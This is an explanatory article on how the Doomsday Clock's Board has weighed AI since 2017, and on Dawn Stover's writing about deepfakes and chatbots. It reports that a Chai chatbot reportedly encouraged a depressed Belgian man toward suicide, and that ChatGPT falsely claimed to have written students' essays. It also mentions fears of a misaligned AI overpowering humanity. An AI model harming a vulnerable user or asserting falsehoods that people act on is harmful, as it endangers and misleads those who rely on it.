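# Dawn Stover on AI and disruptive technologies in the Doomsday Clock

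## Who is Dawn Stover, and who decides what the Doomsday Clock counts?

Dawn Stover is a science journalist and a contributing editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website that scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The Bulletin is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face with its hands a little before midnight. Midnight stands for a catastrophe that humanity has brought on itself. Each January a panel of experts, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board ("the Board"), decides where to set the hands and publishes a statement giving its reasons. For sixty years those reasons were mostly nuclear. They now also include climate change, biological threats and a group of newer dangers that the Bulletin calls "disruptive technologies", including artificial intelligence (AI).

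The Board has warned about AI in its Clock statements, and Stover has written about AI in the Bulletin. Both appear on the same website and are easy to confuse, but the Board is responsible for the statements and Stover for her articles, so neither necessarily represents the other's views.

### Stover's career

Stover began at Harper's and then spent 20 years as an editor at Popular Science, at the time the world's largest-circulation consumer science magazine, according to her Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists author page, *Dawn Stover*. She has also written for Scientific American, New Scientist, The New York Times and publications that cover the American West, and she taught science and environmental reporting at New York University for five years. An older biography, Common Dreams' *Dawn Stover*, adds that she lives in the Pacific Northwest, that one of her articles appeared in the 2010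 Best American Science and Nature Writing, and that another received a special citation from a prize for environmental journalism about the West.

Her work for the Bulletin has mostly been about nuclear power, climate and energy. One of her columns, filed under *Nuclear Energy*, was about the retirement of nuclear power plants. A 2020 Columbia Journalism Review profile of the magazine describes an editorial meeting where the editors were pleased with how many people were reading a Stover story about "SUV shaming". A contributing editor is generally a regular writer rather than a manager, and she appears in the profile as a writer whose story the editors were discussing.

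### What the Clock measures

In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was about to turn from a newsletter into a magazine, and its co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf to design a cover. Her husband was a physicist who had worked on the bomb. Langsdorf first thought of using the symbol for uranium. After listening to the scientists argue about what they had made, she drew a clock to suggest that little time was left to get the weapons under control. Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015, recounted in the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015) that Langsdorf put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye".

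So the starting position was not calculated, and a minute on the Clock has never corresponded to any particular amount of risk. The hand can only show a direction. Rachel Bronson, Benedict's successor, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the Board does not feed data into a computer to get a time, but judges whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years. Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, told reporters in January 2026 that the Clock "does not predict the future" (Levy, 2026, *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*). The move from 89 to 85 seconds that month therefore means that the Board thought matters had got worse, not that catastrophe had become four or five percent likelier.

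Benedict compared the procedure to a doctor's diagnosis. The Board looks at things it can measure, such as the number and type of nuclear weapons, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, ocean acidity and the rate of sea level rise. It also considers things that are hard to measure, including whether governments are keeping the agreements they have signed, and then forms an opinion. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a doctor knows how other patients with the same disease fared, and nobody has a record of past civilizations to check the Board's judgment against.

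The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which was probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Benedict attributes this to how little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. The Clock was moved back to twelve minutes the following year, after Washington and Moscow had installed a direct telephone line and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The Clock makes more sense as a judgment about things that change slowly, such as arsenals, treaties and the habits of leaders, than as a running estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

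The meaning of midnight has also changed. When the hand moved to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, the editors wrote of atomic explosions "from Moscow to Chicago". The Bulletin now defines midnight as the destruction of our world by dangerous technologies of our own making. That definition excludes an asteroid strike but could cover almost any invention, so the Board has to decide which ones are dangerous enough to count.

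The Board also has to combine all of these dangers into a single clock setting. Neither Benedict nor Bronson describes a formula for weighing nuclear warheads against degrees of warming, so an outsider cannot tell how many seconds are due to any one danger.

### Who sets it

For the Clock's first quarter-century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's co-founder and editor, decided when to move the hand. He talked to scientists inside and outside governments and moved it when he thought events called for it. He made the first move in 1949, from seven minutes to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. When he died in 1973, the job passed to the Bulletin's board of directors, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Benedict and Bronson have both said that it passed to the Science and Security Board, but that body took its present form only in 2008, when a vote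 split the old board of directors in two. One half became a governing board, which looks after money and communications, and the other became the Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock and advises the magazine's editors.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* lists eighteen members for 2024. The chair is Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who worked on the first detection of gravitational waves, and the executive chair is Jerry Brown, the former governor of California. Several members specialize in nuclear weapons policy, including Scott Sagan of Stanford and Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House. Susan Solomon, Inez Fung and Raymond Pierrehumbert are climate scientists. David Relman studies microbes, and Asha George runs a commission on defense against biological threats. The members whose work is closest to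 AI are Herb Lin, who works on cyber policy and information warfare, and Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general who writes about technology and war. None of the eighteen biographies mentions a career in AI research. Members can consult colleagues in other fields to form a view on AI, but the Board relies on outside expertise more for AI than for nuclear weapons or climate change.

The Board meets twice a year, Benedict wrote in 2015. It begins discussing the Clock in the fall, and the Bulletin announces the result in January. The members may leave the hand where it is, and they may also move it between announcements. Bronson said that they considered moving it when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 but decided not to, because they had already taken the rising tension into account. Bronson and Benedict describe what goes into the discussion and what comes out of it, but neither explains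 how the members settle disagreements.

Before deciding, the Board consults the Board of Sponsors, a larger and more prestigious body that Albert Einstein founded and whose members have included Stephen Hawking and the British astronomer Martin Rees. The sponsors advise and lend their names but do not set the time. The number of Nobel laureates among them has fallen. Benedict counted 16 in 2015, and the Bulletin reported 13 in *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), nine in *Closer than ever* (2025) and eight in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

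Those last three titles belong to Clock statements, and each has the Board's name on the front, with "Editor, John Mecklin" beneath it. The same line is on the statements for 2017, *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) and *A new abnormal* (2019). Mecklin is a former investigative reporter who joined the Bulletin in 2011 and became its editor in chief in 2014. "Editor" could mean anything from copyediting to writing the whole text. The Columbia Journalism Review described the 2020 statement as "authored by Mecklin", which suggests that he does much of the writing, though the Board still makes the judgment and is responsible for the wording.

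A journalist drafts the statement, and journalists can also sit on the Board. Elizabeth Kolbert, who writes about climate for The New Yorker, was a member in 2020, so Stover's profession would not have kept her off it. But Stover's name is not on the 2024 list or on the front of any of these statements, and her own biography, which is detailed enough to name the hiking magazines she has written for, doesn't mention the Clock. She may have commented on a draft, but there is no evidence that she has helped to set the hand or write a statement. Formally, the Board also advises the magazine's staff, rather than the staff advising the Board. Clock statements about AI therefore shouldn't be read as Stover's views, or her articles as the Board's.

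### How the Clock came to count more than nuclear war

From 1949 until 2007, the Clock's hand moved mainly in response to nuclear news. It moved forward for the hydrogen bomb, the Indian test of 1974, and the tests by India and Pakistan in 1998. It moved back for arms control treaties, and reached its farthest point from midnight, 17 minutes, in 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals. Other worries came up occasionally. In 1980 the editors mentioned "crises of resources" and a trend toward irrationality in the conduct of nations, but their main charge was still that the two superpowers could not give up their weapons.

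In January 2007, the Bulletin formally announced that the Clock would also take account of climate change, developments in the life sciences and "other emerging technologies". It argued that the dangers of climate change were "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. They would be less dramatic in the short term but could do drastic harm within three or four decades. Inkstain's *Scaaary* (2007), a blog post by a journalist who covered both subjects, quotes this passage from that year's statement.

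Benedict, who had pushed for the change, explained why in a conversation with Mecklin (2025), *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*. When she arrived in 2005, nuclear weapons were fading from political debate and the magazine was "everywhere", with articles on human rights and regional wars. She wanted to bring it back to science and technology. The founders had been interested in all sorts of technologies and the good or harm they might do, so she saw the wider Clock as a return to the original idea. While working at a foundation that funded the Bulletin, she had also noticed how much communications people envied the Clock as a way of reaching the public. The 2007 announcement took place on both sides of the Atlantic, with Hawking and Rees in London, and CNN carried it live. Until then the hand had moved every few years with little fuss, according to a 2015 University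 of Chicago article.

Some of the Bulletin's board members thought that adding other technologies would dilute the mission, and the board was still arguing about the change when Mecklin arrived four years later. The Chicago Tribune made the same complaint about climate. Benedict is right that the magazine's interest in climate was not new, since it had run an article on altering the climate in 1961 and a cover story on global warming in 1978. But this history shows only that the founders worried about many technologies, not that a single clock hand can usefully represent them all. The objectors had a point, because the more dangers the Board counts, the harder it is for a reader to know what a move means.

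The newer technologies at first made little difference to how the Bulletin explained the Clock to the public. Benedict's 2015 guide discussed nuclear weapons and climate change, described the Board as experts in those two fields, and did not mention AI. The magazine's coverage was already changing, though. When Mecklin arrived in 2011, it covered nuclear issues, climate and biosecurity, and the last of these gradually became "disruptive technologies". He saw the new name as an opening to cover AI. He had been going to evening talks at an AI research institute since about 2006, which convinced him that AI would be "a major deal", and he could think of nothing more disruptive. This explains how AI got into the magazine, but it doesn't show that Mecklin put AI on the Clock, because that decision belonged to the Board.

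Mecklin's editorials give a fair idea of how the Bulletin's thinking had widened by the end of the decade. They are signed introductions to issues of the magazine, so they carry his authority and not the Board's. In *The new threat matrix* (2018), he cited Rabinowitch, who had written that the founders expected the bomb to be only the first of many dangerous gifts from the "Pandora's box of modern science". Mecklin wrote that climate change now counted as much as nuclear weapons in setting the Clock, and that cyberweapons, synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), AI and advanced robotics were "potential threats" to civilization and so also the Bulletin's business. Most of the editorial concerned what might happen when these technologies were combined. He asked whether AI and cyberweapons together could upset the nuclear balance that had held since the Second World War, and whether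 swarms of cooperating drones could give some country a sudden military advantage. He did not estimate how likely these outcomes were.

Two years later, introducing the magazine's 75th anniversary issue, Mecklin (2020) went further. He wrote that discoveries in genetic engineering, AI, robotics and neurotechnology were arriving so fast that it was hard to keep track of them, and that managing them was as important as the task the atomic scientists had faced after Hiroshima. He thought it was also harder, because there were more threats, they increasingly overlapped, and the internet spread lies about them. Even so, he called only nuclear weapons and climate change "existential", which he defined as capable of ending civilization and perhaps the species. He called the newer technologies "dual-use", meaning that the same discovery can serve good or harmful ends. Earlier that year he had told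 the Columbia Journalism Review that disruptive technologies were a "threat multiplier" for the other two, meaning that they make other dangers worse, whether or not they could cause a catastrophe alone.

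## What have the Clock statements said about AI?

The Board has warned about AI by name since at least 2019, but it has never moved the Clock because of AI alone. AI was not among the reasons it gave for the moves of 2018, 2020 and 2023, but it was one of several in 2025 and 2026.

Recent Clock statements open with a main text in which the Board announces and explains the setting. Longer sections follow on nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and disruptive technologies. The Board can discuss AI in the disruptive technologies section without giving it as a reason for the setting, so the table distinguishes between a passing mention of AI, a warning that AI is a danger, and the use of AI as part of the case for moving the hand.

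| Year | Time to midnight | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2½ minutes (closer) | General warning about emerging technologies |
| 2018 | 2 minutes (closer) | Autonomous weapons a danger; no mention of AI by name |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | A danger |
| 2020 | 100 seconds (closer) | Not a stated reason for the move |
| 2021 | 100 seconds | A danger, according to a press summary |
| 2022 | 100 seconds | Passing mention, as a tool of surveillance |
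| 2023 | 90 seconds (closer) | Absent from the main text |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | A danger, discussed at length |
| 2025 | 89 seconds (closer) | One of several reasons for the move |
| 2026 | 85 seconds (closer) | One of several reasons for the move |

### Autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2019

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' history of the settings, the Board set the Clock to three minutes to midnight in January 2015 because of climate change and the modernization of nuclear arsenals, and left it there in January 2016. The Board moved it to two and a half minutes in 2017, which Bronson later partly attributed to reckless approaches to nuclear weapons and a growing disregard for expertise, especially on climate change. The Board also warned in general terms, in 2017 and again in 2018, that innovation was moving faster than society could follow and that "a host of emerging technologies"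 posed potentially existential threats that were still limited but needed watching.

In 2018 the Board moved the Clock to two minutes to midnight, mainly because of North Korea's weapons program, bad relations between Washington and Moscow, and the American retreat from international leadership. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement for that year has a section on emerging technologies, but the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. The section warns about autonomous weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision, the hacking of internet-connected devices, and the misuse of synthetic biology. Autonomous weapons depend on some form of AI, but the Board treated them as a new kind of weapon and did not discuss the technology behind them or its other uses. It asked countries to set up institutions to look for and deal with catastrophic misuses of new technologies,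 autonomous weapons in particular.

A year later the Board did discuss AI by name. The Clock stayed at two minutes to midnight, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2019 statement has a paragraph on "machine intelligence", which the Board thought was advancing at a rapid and largely unmanaged pace. Autonomous weapons were still its main worry, but it also expected AI to have growing military, economic and social effects in the coming decades. It wanted the international community to develop a cooperative system for getting the benefits while limiting the harm, but did not describe how such a system might work. None of the six actions for leaders and citizens at the end of the statement concerns AI.

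### Information warfare, 2019 to 2023

The Board gave information warfare much more attention than AI in 2019. The opening paragraph said it had made both nuclear weapons and climate change more dangerous during the year. The Board conceded that propaganda was old, but said the internet had made it possible to reach huge audiences cheaply and anonymously, and to fit different lies to different groups. People who cannot agree on basic facts will have trouble agreeing on an arms treaty or on cuts in emissions. This argument was about social media and the leaders who used it to deceive. It did not depend on AI, which the Board discussed separately, among the other disruptive technologies.

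In 2020, the Board moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight and wrote that two existential dangers, nuclear war and climate change, now came with "a threat multiplier, cyber-enabled information warfare, that undercuts society's ability to respond", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' history. The Board also blamed political leaders for a new willingness to reject negotiations and institutions. Speaking to the Columbia Journalism Review that year, Mecklin used "threat multiplier" more broadly, applying it to disruptive technologies in general. AI can help with information warfare, for instance by producing deepfakes (audio or video altered or generated by software so that someone appears to say or do what they did not). But the Board was describing information warfare, so it is inaccurate to quote its 2020 sentence as a verdict on AI.

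The Clock stayed at 100 seconds to midnight in 2021. The Independent later listed AI among the concerns the scientists had noted, along with nuclear war, Covid-19, climate change and online misinformation. The list doesn't show how much weight the Board gave AI.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022) gave AI very little weight, mentioning it only in a paragraph about China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. The Board reported that AI and facial recognition systems meant to detect people's emotions had been tested there, and that China wanted standards for facial recognition that could tell people apart by ethnic group. It called the possible spread of this technology a threat to human rights and "therefore" to civilization. That inference needs more argument, since a government can oppress its people for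 a long time without ending civilization. The Board left the Clock's hand where it was, and none of its thirteen recommendations dealt with AI, though one dealt with internet misinformation.

The Clock did move in January 2023, to 90 seconds to midnight, mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine. The main text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), covers the war and its effects on nuclear risk, biological weapons and climate policy. Neither it nor the longer summary in the Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), mentions AI. Under disinformation and disruptive technology, the Bulletin listed election denial, Russian control of the news, surveillance in Xinjiang and Russian threats against satellites. ChatGPT had come out less than two months earlier, so the Board had little time to consider it.

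### Generative AI and existential risk in 2024

By January 2024, the Board had had a full year to consider generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it called the advance of generative AI the past year's most significant development in disruptive technology, but it left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight.

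The Board also noted that large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, had become sophisticated enough that some respected experts feared further progress could pose an existential risk. Other experts, it noted, thought that risk highly speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. The Board called the matter "highly contested" and did not say which group was right.

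The Board argued that AI, because it is software, can physically hurt people only if it is linked to a device that can change the physical world. If someone connected ChatGPT to the nuclear launch button, the Board wrote, the existential threat to humanity would come "from nuclear weapons, not AI". It acknowledged that bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems could pose existential threats. On this view, the danger depends on what AI is connected to, and the people who connect it are to blame.

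This is a sensible way to think about a launch button, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because people connect software to equipment all the time. The Board itself gave the example of a robotic laboratory that researchers had connected to the output of language models to make new materials.

The rest of the section covered dangers that did not depend on the answer to the existential question. AI could speed up the corruption of public information and so keep the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This was the 2020 argument about information warfare with AI added. Armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, simulation and training, and the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous, nonnuclear weapons within two years. The Board had also grown more worried about surveillance since 2022. It now thought AI was helping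 authoritarian governments watch their citizens, censor what they see and manipulate public opinion, and it named China as a leader in these practices.

The Board was fairly hopeful about regulation. It welcomed a proposed European Union law, an executive order by President Biden, the Bletchley Declaration endorsed by 28 countries, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI supported by 51 states. Governments would first have to agree on which fields, such as the military and biotechnology, needed common rules, and then on what the rules should be and how to carry them out.

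### AI as one reason among several in 2025

In January 2025 the Board moved the Clock one second closer to midnight, to 89 seconds. It explained that the world was already so close to disaster that even one second should count as a warning of extreme danger. It said it made the move because leaders had failed to change course on a range of worsening trends, and this time the main text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement included AI among them.

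The Board raised three concerns about AI in that text. It thought that rapid advances in AI had made terrorists or governments more likely to learn to design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. Armies had used AI to help choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East, which raised the question of how far machines would make military decisions, including nuclear ones. AI was also making false information easier to spread and harder to detect. The Board again used the term "threat multiplier", this time for misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories, which AI made worse.

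The longer section on disruptive technologies gave more detail about military uses of AI. Israel had reportedly used an AI-based system to draw up target lists in Gaza. The United States was asking contractors to build AI into its nonnuclear command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. According to public statements, Russia planned to do the same for its nuclear forces. The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, had said that a human would always make the final decision to use them, but that AI might become part of the systems advising that person.

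In 2024 the Board reported that some experts found the existential risk from AI highly speculative. In 2025 it made that judgment itself, calling the potential for large language models to be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative". In the same sentence, though, it predicted that the dangers, "existential or otherwise", would increase with each new generation of models.

It also amended its argument about physical links. In the new version, AI could do physical harm through a device or through "decisions that humans make about that world". This describes the problem better but is much less reassuring than the original, because it includes programs that only write text, as long as someone acts on what they write.

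As in 2024, the Board praised the first steps toward regulation and repeated its point about agreeing first on fields and then on rules. It was less satisfied with the response to risks in biology, writing that governments and scientists widely recognized the danger of combining AI with biological research but hesitated to restrict the combination for fear of missing important discoveries.

### The 2026 statement

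The Board moved the hand to 85 seconds to midnight on January 27, 2026. The Clock is still there in early December, and the next announcement is due in January. In the opening paragraph of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement, the Board blamed Russia, China, the United States and other major countries for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It said their rivalry was undermining the cooperation needed to reduce dangers including nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence". The Board attributed the move to a "failure of leadership", including a failure to deal with AI.

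AI is the only one of the four that the Board called "potential", but the list ends with "other apocalyptic dangers", and the next sentence refers to all of them as existential risks. This sounds more alarmed than the previous year's "highly speculative". The Board's fuller discussion of disruptive technologies doesn't settle whether it became more alarmed, because it no longer includes the sentence about existential risk or the argument about physical links. In 2025 the Board described the public debate as being about "possible existential risks", and it now describes it as being about "potential risks". The Board may have changed its mind, but a phrase at the end of a list is weak evidence of that, and an editor may just have tightened the wording.

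That fuller discussion, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published as a separate page, has nine paragraphs. AI figures in the first six, and the last three cover cuts to American science and the military competition in space. The discussion begins with language models, which people were using in "critical processes" despite doubts about their accuracy and their tendency to "hallucinate", or produce false statements that look true. The Board reported that this had caused a debate, but it did not identify the processes, estimate how often the models were wrong or describe an accident.

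The passage on nuclear weapons is stronger. The Board considered AI in military logistics and planning relatively benign. It was worried about command and control, especially decisions to use weapons, and most of all nuclear weapons. It argued that even if a human always makes the final decision, relying too heavily on "black-box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, could be a serious danger. The Board did not explain why, but an officer who has a few minutes to act on a computer's advice, and no way to check it, may have little control over the result. False alarms also happen without AI. In 1995 the Russian military mistook a US-Norwegian scientific rocket for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to attack, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' history.

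The statement now barely discusses lethal autonomous weapons, the Board's main worry about AI in 2019, and mentions "autonomous systems" only as one item in a list of military uses. It repeats the remark by the head of Strategic Command from the previous year's statement in nearly the same words, and still says it was made "recently".

The Board was more cautious about AI's role in biology in the detailed section than in the main text. In the detailed section, it said AI had very accurately predicted the structure of proteins and other molecules, and that "some researchers" feared its use in designing new pathogens. In the main text, it described the threat without attributing the concern to researchers, as the possible design of pathogens against which humans have no effective defenses. It did not estimate how close anyone was to doing this.

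The language about disinformation became firmer between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 statement said that AI-enabled distortion "may be" an important factor in preventing the world from dealing with its major threats, while the 2026 statement said it "will likely remain" an important obstacle. Deepfakes "could" have consequential effects according to the first statement, and "will" have them according to the second unless someone introduces controls. As a new example, the Board cited AI-generated videos, distributed by President Trump, that announced the "medbed", an imaginary medical treatment from a conspiracy theory. It also noted that Russia and China had used deepfakes in their own campaigns and that many media platforms were giving up on moderating content.

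The Board was no longer hopeful about regulation. The Trump administration had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety. The Board called this a dangerous choice of innovation over safety and saw the same preference in other major powers. The European Union's AI Act had come into force, but the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken it.

The main text ends with four recommendations, and two of them involve AI:

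- The international community should cooperate on "meaningful measures" to make it less likely that anyone will use AI to create biological threats. The same recommendation covers mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that might escape natural controls on their growth.
- The United States, Russia and China should discuss "meaningful guidelines" for AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control.

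These January 2026 recommendations ask governments to keep AI from worsening two older dangers, nuclear war and engineered disease. They are more focused than the cooperative system of 2019, since they name particular uses of AI and, in the military case, the three countries that need to talk. They are still vaguer than the Board's nuclear advice, which includes observing the existing moratorium on explosive nuclear tests. An outsider can tell whether a country has tested a bomb, but would struggle to judge whether a guideline was meaningful. The Board asked nothing of AI companies in either recommendation, and neither covers the accuracy of language models. It wrote elsewhere that governing AI and social media platforms was essential to truth and democracy, but didn't specify what form that governance should take.

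## What has Stover written about AI and about the Clock?

Stover has published one long essay about AI, which covers chatbots and mental health, and two interviews on the related subjects of deepfakes and election security. The essay never mentions the Doomsday Clock, and no column has turned up in which she explains or defends counting AI in the Clock.

One other article by Stover might come closer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists filed it under climate change, disruptive technologies and nuclear risk, three of the Clock's main subjects, so she may have compared them there. But the Clock probably wasn't her main subject, because the Bulletin didn't file the article under its "Doomsday Clock" category, which it used for a piece by Thomas Gaulkin in the same list.

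In December 2025 Stover compiled a sampling of the year's essays by new writers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) advertised it in a newsletter as insights on nuclear weapons and AI, but noted that the submissions had been mostly about nuclear risk. Its examples were an explainer on *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, and an analysis of how to confront Russia's nuclear threats. The selection is poor evidence of what Stover thinks about AI, because choosing an essay doesn't require agreeing with it.

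### Deepfakes and the "information apocalypse"

In *Garlin Gilchrist*, Stover (2018) interviewed the head of the University of Michigan's new Center for Social Media Responsibility, who had worked in computing and community organizing. According to her introduction, Gilchrist thought deepfakes could eventually lead to an "information apocalypse", in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction and give up trying.

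Giving up on telling real videos from fake ones is worse than being fooled by one. A correction may fix a false belief that came from a fake video, but someone who has decided that any video might be fake has no reason to trust the correction either. This distrust also helps liars, since a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as a deepfake.

Stover wrote that deepfakes in the wrong hands could even become weapons for triggering a domestic or international crisis. She presumably got this from Gilchrist, though she didn't attribute the sentence to him, and she gave no example in her introduction. One example would be a fake recording of a president announcing a missile attack, which would have to fool the other side for only a few minutes. Governments can check such a claim with radar and satellites, so the fake would be most dangerous when those were already giving confusing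 signals.

Gilchrist wanted an effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Computer scientists and engineers would work with social scientists, who understand how fake news moves through social networks and how to reward people for spreading accurate information. He was right that detection software would not be enough, because people often share a story without caring much whether it is true. But the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison, because it had a single employer and a clear end point. Work against deepfakes would never be finished, since the people who make them can study each new defense and find a way around it.

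In January 2019, seven months after the interview, the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced that year's Clock statement by warning that "fact is becoming indistinguishable from fiction". Stover had used nearly the same words to summarize Gilchrist. The phrase is common, though, and there is no evidence that the interview influenced the statement.

### "Will AI make us crazy?"

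Five years later, in *Will AI make us crazy?*, Stover (2023) wrote about AI in her own voice. She begins with the warnings, common that year, that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could overpower and destroy humanity. She doesn't dispute them, but turns to the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who had told The Guardian that the real danger was that people would use technology "to become mutually unintelligible" and then "die through insanity, essentially". As Stover explains it, they would lack the understanding and self-interest that survival requires.

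Lanier is still predicting extinction, but he disagrees with people who fear a takeover about how it would happen. In his version, people would destroy themselves without any machine rebelling. How plausible this is depends on how complete the breakdown has to be. Societies have survived long periods in which large groups found each other incomprehensible, such as the European wars of religion, and people who cannot agree about politics can usually still grow food and run hospitals.

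After the opening, Stover mostly leaves extinction aside and writes about the health of individuals. She doesn't ask at what point misunderstanding would become fatal. She places the fear that AI could be as great a threat as nuclear war "at one extreme" of the worries about AI, which is the closest she comes to giving an opinion on existential risk.

Stover argues that people hand more and more of their thinking to chatbots and get worse at thinking as a result. Chatbots sometimes give false answers in the same confident tone as true ones, and people believe them. These false answers begin to crowd out human writing, in a country where many people already disagree about basic facts and anyone can use AI to make a convincing fake video. Eventually, in her view, nobody can tell fact from fiction, and that could literally drive people mad.

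### Dependence and confident errors

Stover cites Robert Hanna, an independent philosopher, about dependence on AI. He worries less that students will use chatbots to cheat than that they will refuse to think and write for themselves. He compares this to taking drugs to be happy instead of becoming happy by doing hard things. Stover herself connects this to Lanier, writing that people who no longer need to acquire knowledge or express thoughts might become cognitively impaired and lose the ability to understand one another.

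Neither of them measures anyone's thinking. People gave up a lot of mental arithmetic when calculators became cheap, and they can still understand one another. But writing is a larger part of thinking than arithmetic is, so the example of calculators is only mildly reassuring.

Stover also reports a conversation between US senator Chris Murphy and a group of teenagers about his bill to restrict the algorithms that social media companies use to recommend content to them. The teenagers told him the algorithms were essential to their lives, and a teacher whispered to him afterward that they didn't realize how addicted they were. The story is about TikTok and YouTube, though, and it comes from a politician who was promoting a bill on the subject.

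For research on chatbots themselves, Stover cites a 2022 study by Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina, who analyzed in-depth interviews with 14 users of Replika, a companion chatbot. They found that people in distress and without human company can become attached to a chatbot if they feel it gives them emotional support, encouragement and security. Xie and Pentina thought this could be useful in therapy but could also cause addiction and harm real relationships. Fourteen interviews are enough to show that such attachments happen and how they feel to users, but not how common they are or whether they usually do harm. People who choose a companion app may also bond with software more readily than people who use ChatGPT for practical tasks.

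Stover's claims about errors are better supported. She explains that a chatbot learns from enormous amounts of online text, chosen more for quantity than quality, and produces words that are likely to go together, so it can make things up even when its training material was accurate. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that training it to be more cautious would make it refuse more questions. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing when the newspaper had first reported on AI, all three repeatedly gave detailed but wrong answers.

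Her best point is that these mistakes are dangerous because chatbots are usually right. People stop checking a source that is only occasionally wrong, whereas they soon learn to ignore one that is wrong half the time. A chatbot also has no facial expressions that might reveal a mistake, and in 2023 its users typically couldn't see where its information came from. Many chatbots now link to their sources, which makes checking easier.

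One of Stover's examples supports this point better than it supports the worry about plagiarism, which is what she uses it for. In May 2023 a professor at Texas A&M University gave failing grades to an entire class because ChatGPT had answered that it wrote every student's essay. The professor trusted a chatbot too much, on a question it could not reliably answer, and the students suffered for it.

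### From confusion to mental illness

The weakest step is the last one, from confusion to mental illness. Lanier uses "insanity" to mean that people fail to understand each other. Stover's statistics are about illness in the medical sense: 5.5 percent of American adults had a serious mental illness in 2021, more than 20 percent of adolescents had a major episode of depression, and the suicide rate rose by about 36 percent between 2000 and 2021. Either problem could occur without the other. Stover connects them by claiming that being unable to tell fact from fiction could be literally maddening, but she gives no evidence for this.

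The figures also end before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they can't show its effects, but they do show that many people, especially young ones, were already unwell before it arrived. According to Stover, mental illness in the United States has been rising for at least a generation, so the rise began before smartphones too.

Stover uses research on social media to fill the gap. The US Surgeon General warned in May 2023 that adolescents aged 12 to 15 who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. Stover points out that he didn't mention chatbots.

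Stover relies for the connection on a letter to the journal Nature by David Greenfield, of a center for internet addiction, and Shivan Bhavnani, of an institute for investment in mental health. They argued that generative AI could learn a user's interests and moods and make social media more addictive. It might, for example, recommend a video in which avatars of trusted friends and relatives endorse an unhealthy diet. This is believable, because social media companies already make money by holding people's attention and would want a better way to do it. But Greenfield and Bhavnani were warning about what might happen, and they also expected AI to help people learn.

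### Chatbots as therapists

Stover acknowledges that most health researchers saw AI as good for mental health. She fairly presents their case that chatbots are cheaper than therapists, are available at any hour, and can remind patients to take their medication, and that some people would rather confide in a chatbot than in a doctor. Her main evidence is a Vanderbilt University study of adult patients at a large hospital, in which face-to-face screening combined with a machine-learning algorithm predicted suicidal thoughts and attempts better than screening alone. That result is useful, but it concerns software that estimates a patient's risk and provides little evidence about whether talking to a chatbot makes anybody better.

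The idea of a computer therapist is much older than ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built one called Eliza in 1966 as a spoof, and was alarmed when people took to it. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with the program. Eliza was extremely simple by modern standards, so a machine evidently doesn't need to be very capable for people to confide in it.

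The essay also describes a chatbot character with the same name. A Belgian man known as Pierre, who was depressed and anxious about climate change, exchanged messages with "Eliza" for six weeks on an app called Chai. The Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that the conversations grew increasingly disturbing and turned to suicide. Pierre took his own life, and his wife believes he would not have done so without the chatbot's encouragement.

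She may well be right, but one case can't show how often this happens, or how many lonely people a chatbot has helped through a bad night. Pierre was already ill when he started using the app, but that hardly excuses the app, because people in distress are especially likely to want something to talk to, and Chai's makers had not designed it for therapy.

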